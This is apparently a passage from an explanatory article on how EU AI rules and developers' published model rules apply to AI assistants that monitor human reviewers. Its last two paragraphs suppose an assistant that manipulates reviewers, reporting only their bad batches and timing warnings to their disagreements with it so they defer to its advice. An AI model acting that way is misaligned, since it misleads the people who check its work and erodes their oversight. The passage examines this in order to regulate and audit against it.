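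Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the stand-alone group includes systems used in employment. The employment category covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour. A tool that tracks a reviewer's accuracy, or hands their cases to a model when they tire, could therefore count as high-risk even if the assistant it monitors does not.

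### What developers' rules add

Developers' published rules set a lower threshold than Article 5, because they do not require significant harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution permits Claude models to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users towards its own agenda, and list selective emphasis as one way of doing so. An assistant that reported only a reviewer's bad batches would conflict with both documents.

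Such rules describe how a model ought to behave, but a company that builds a review tool on the model can still tune the tool so that reviewers accept the AI's advice more often. A single conversation might not reveal this, because each message could be true and polite. An auditor would need the log to check whether the warnings came after the reviewer's errors or after their disagreements with the AI.
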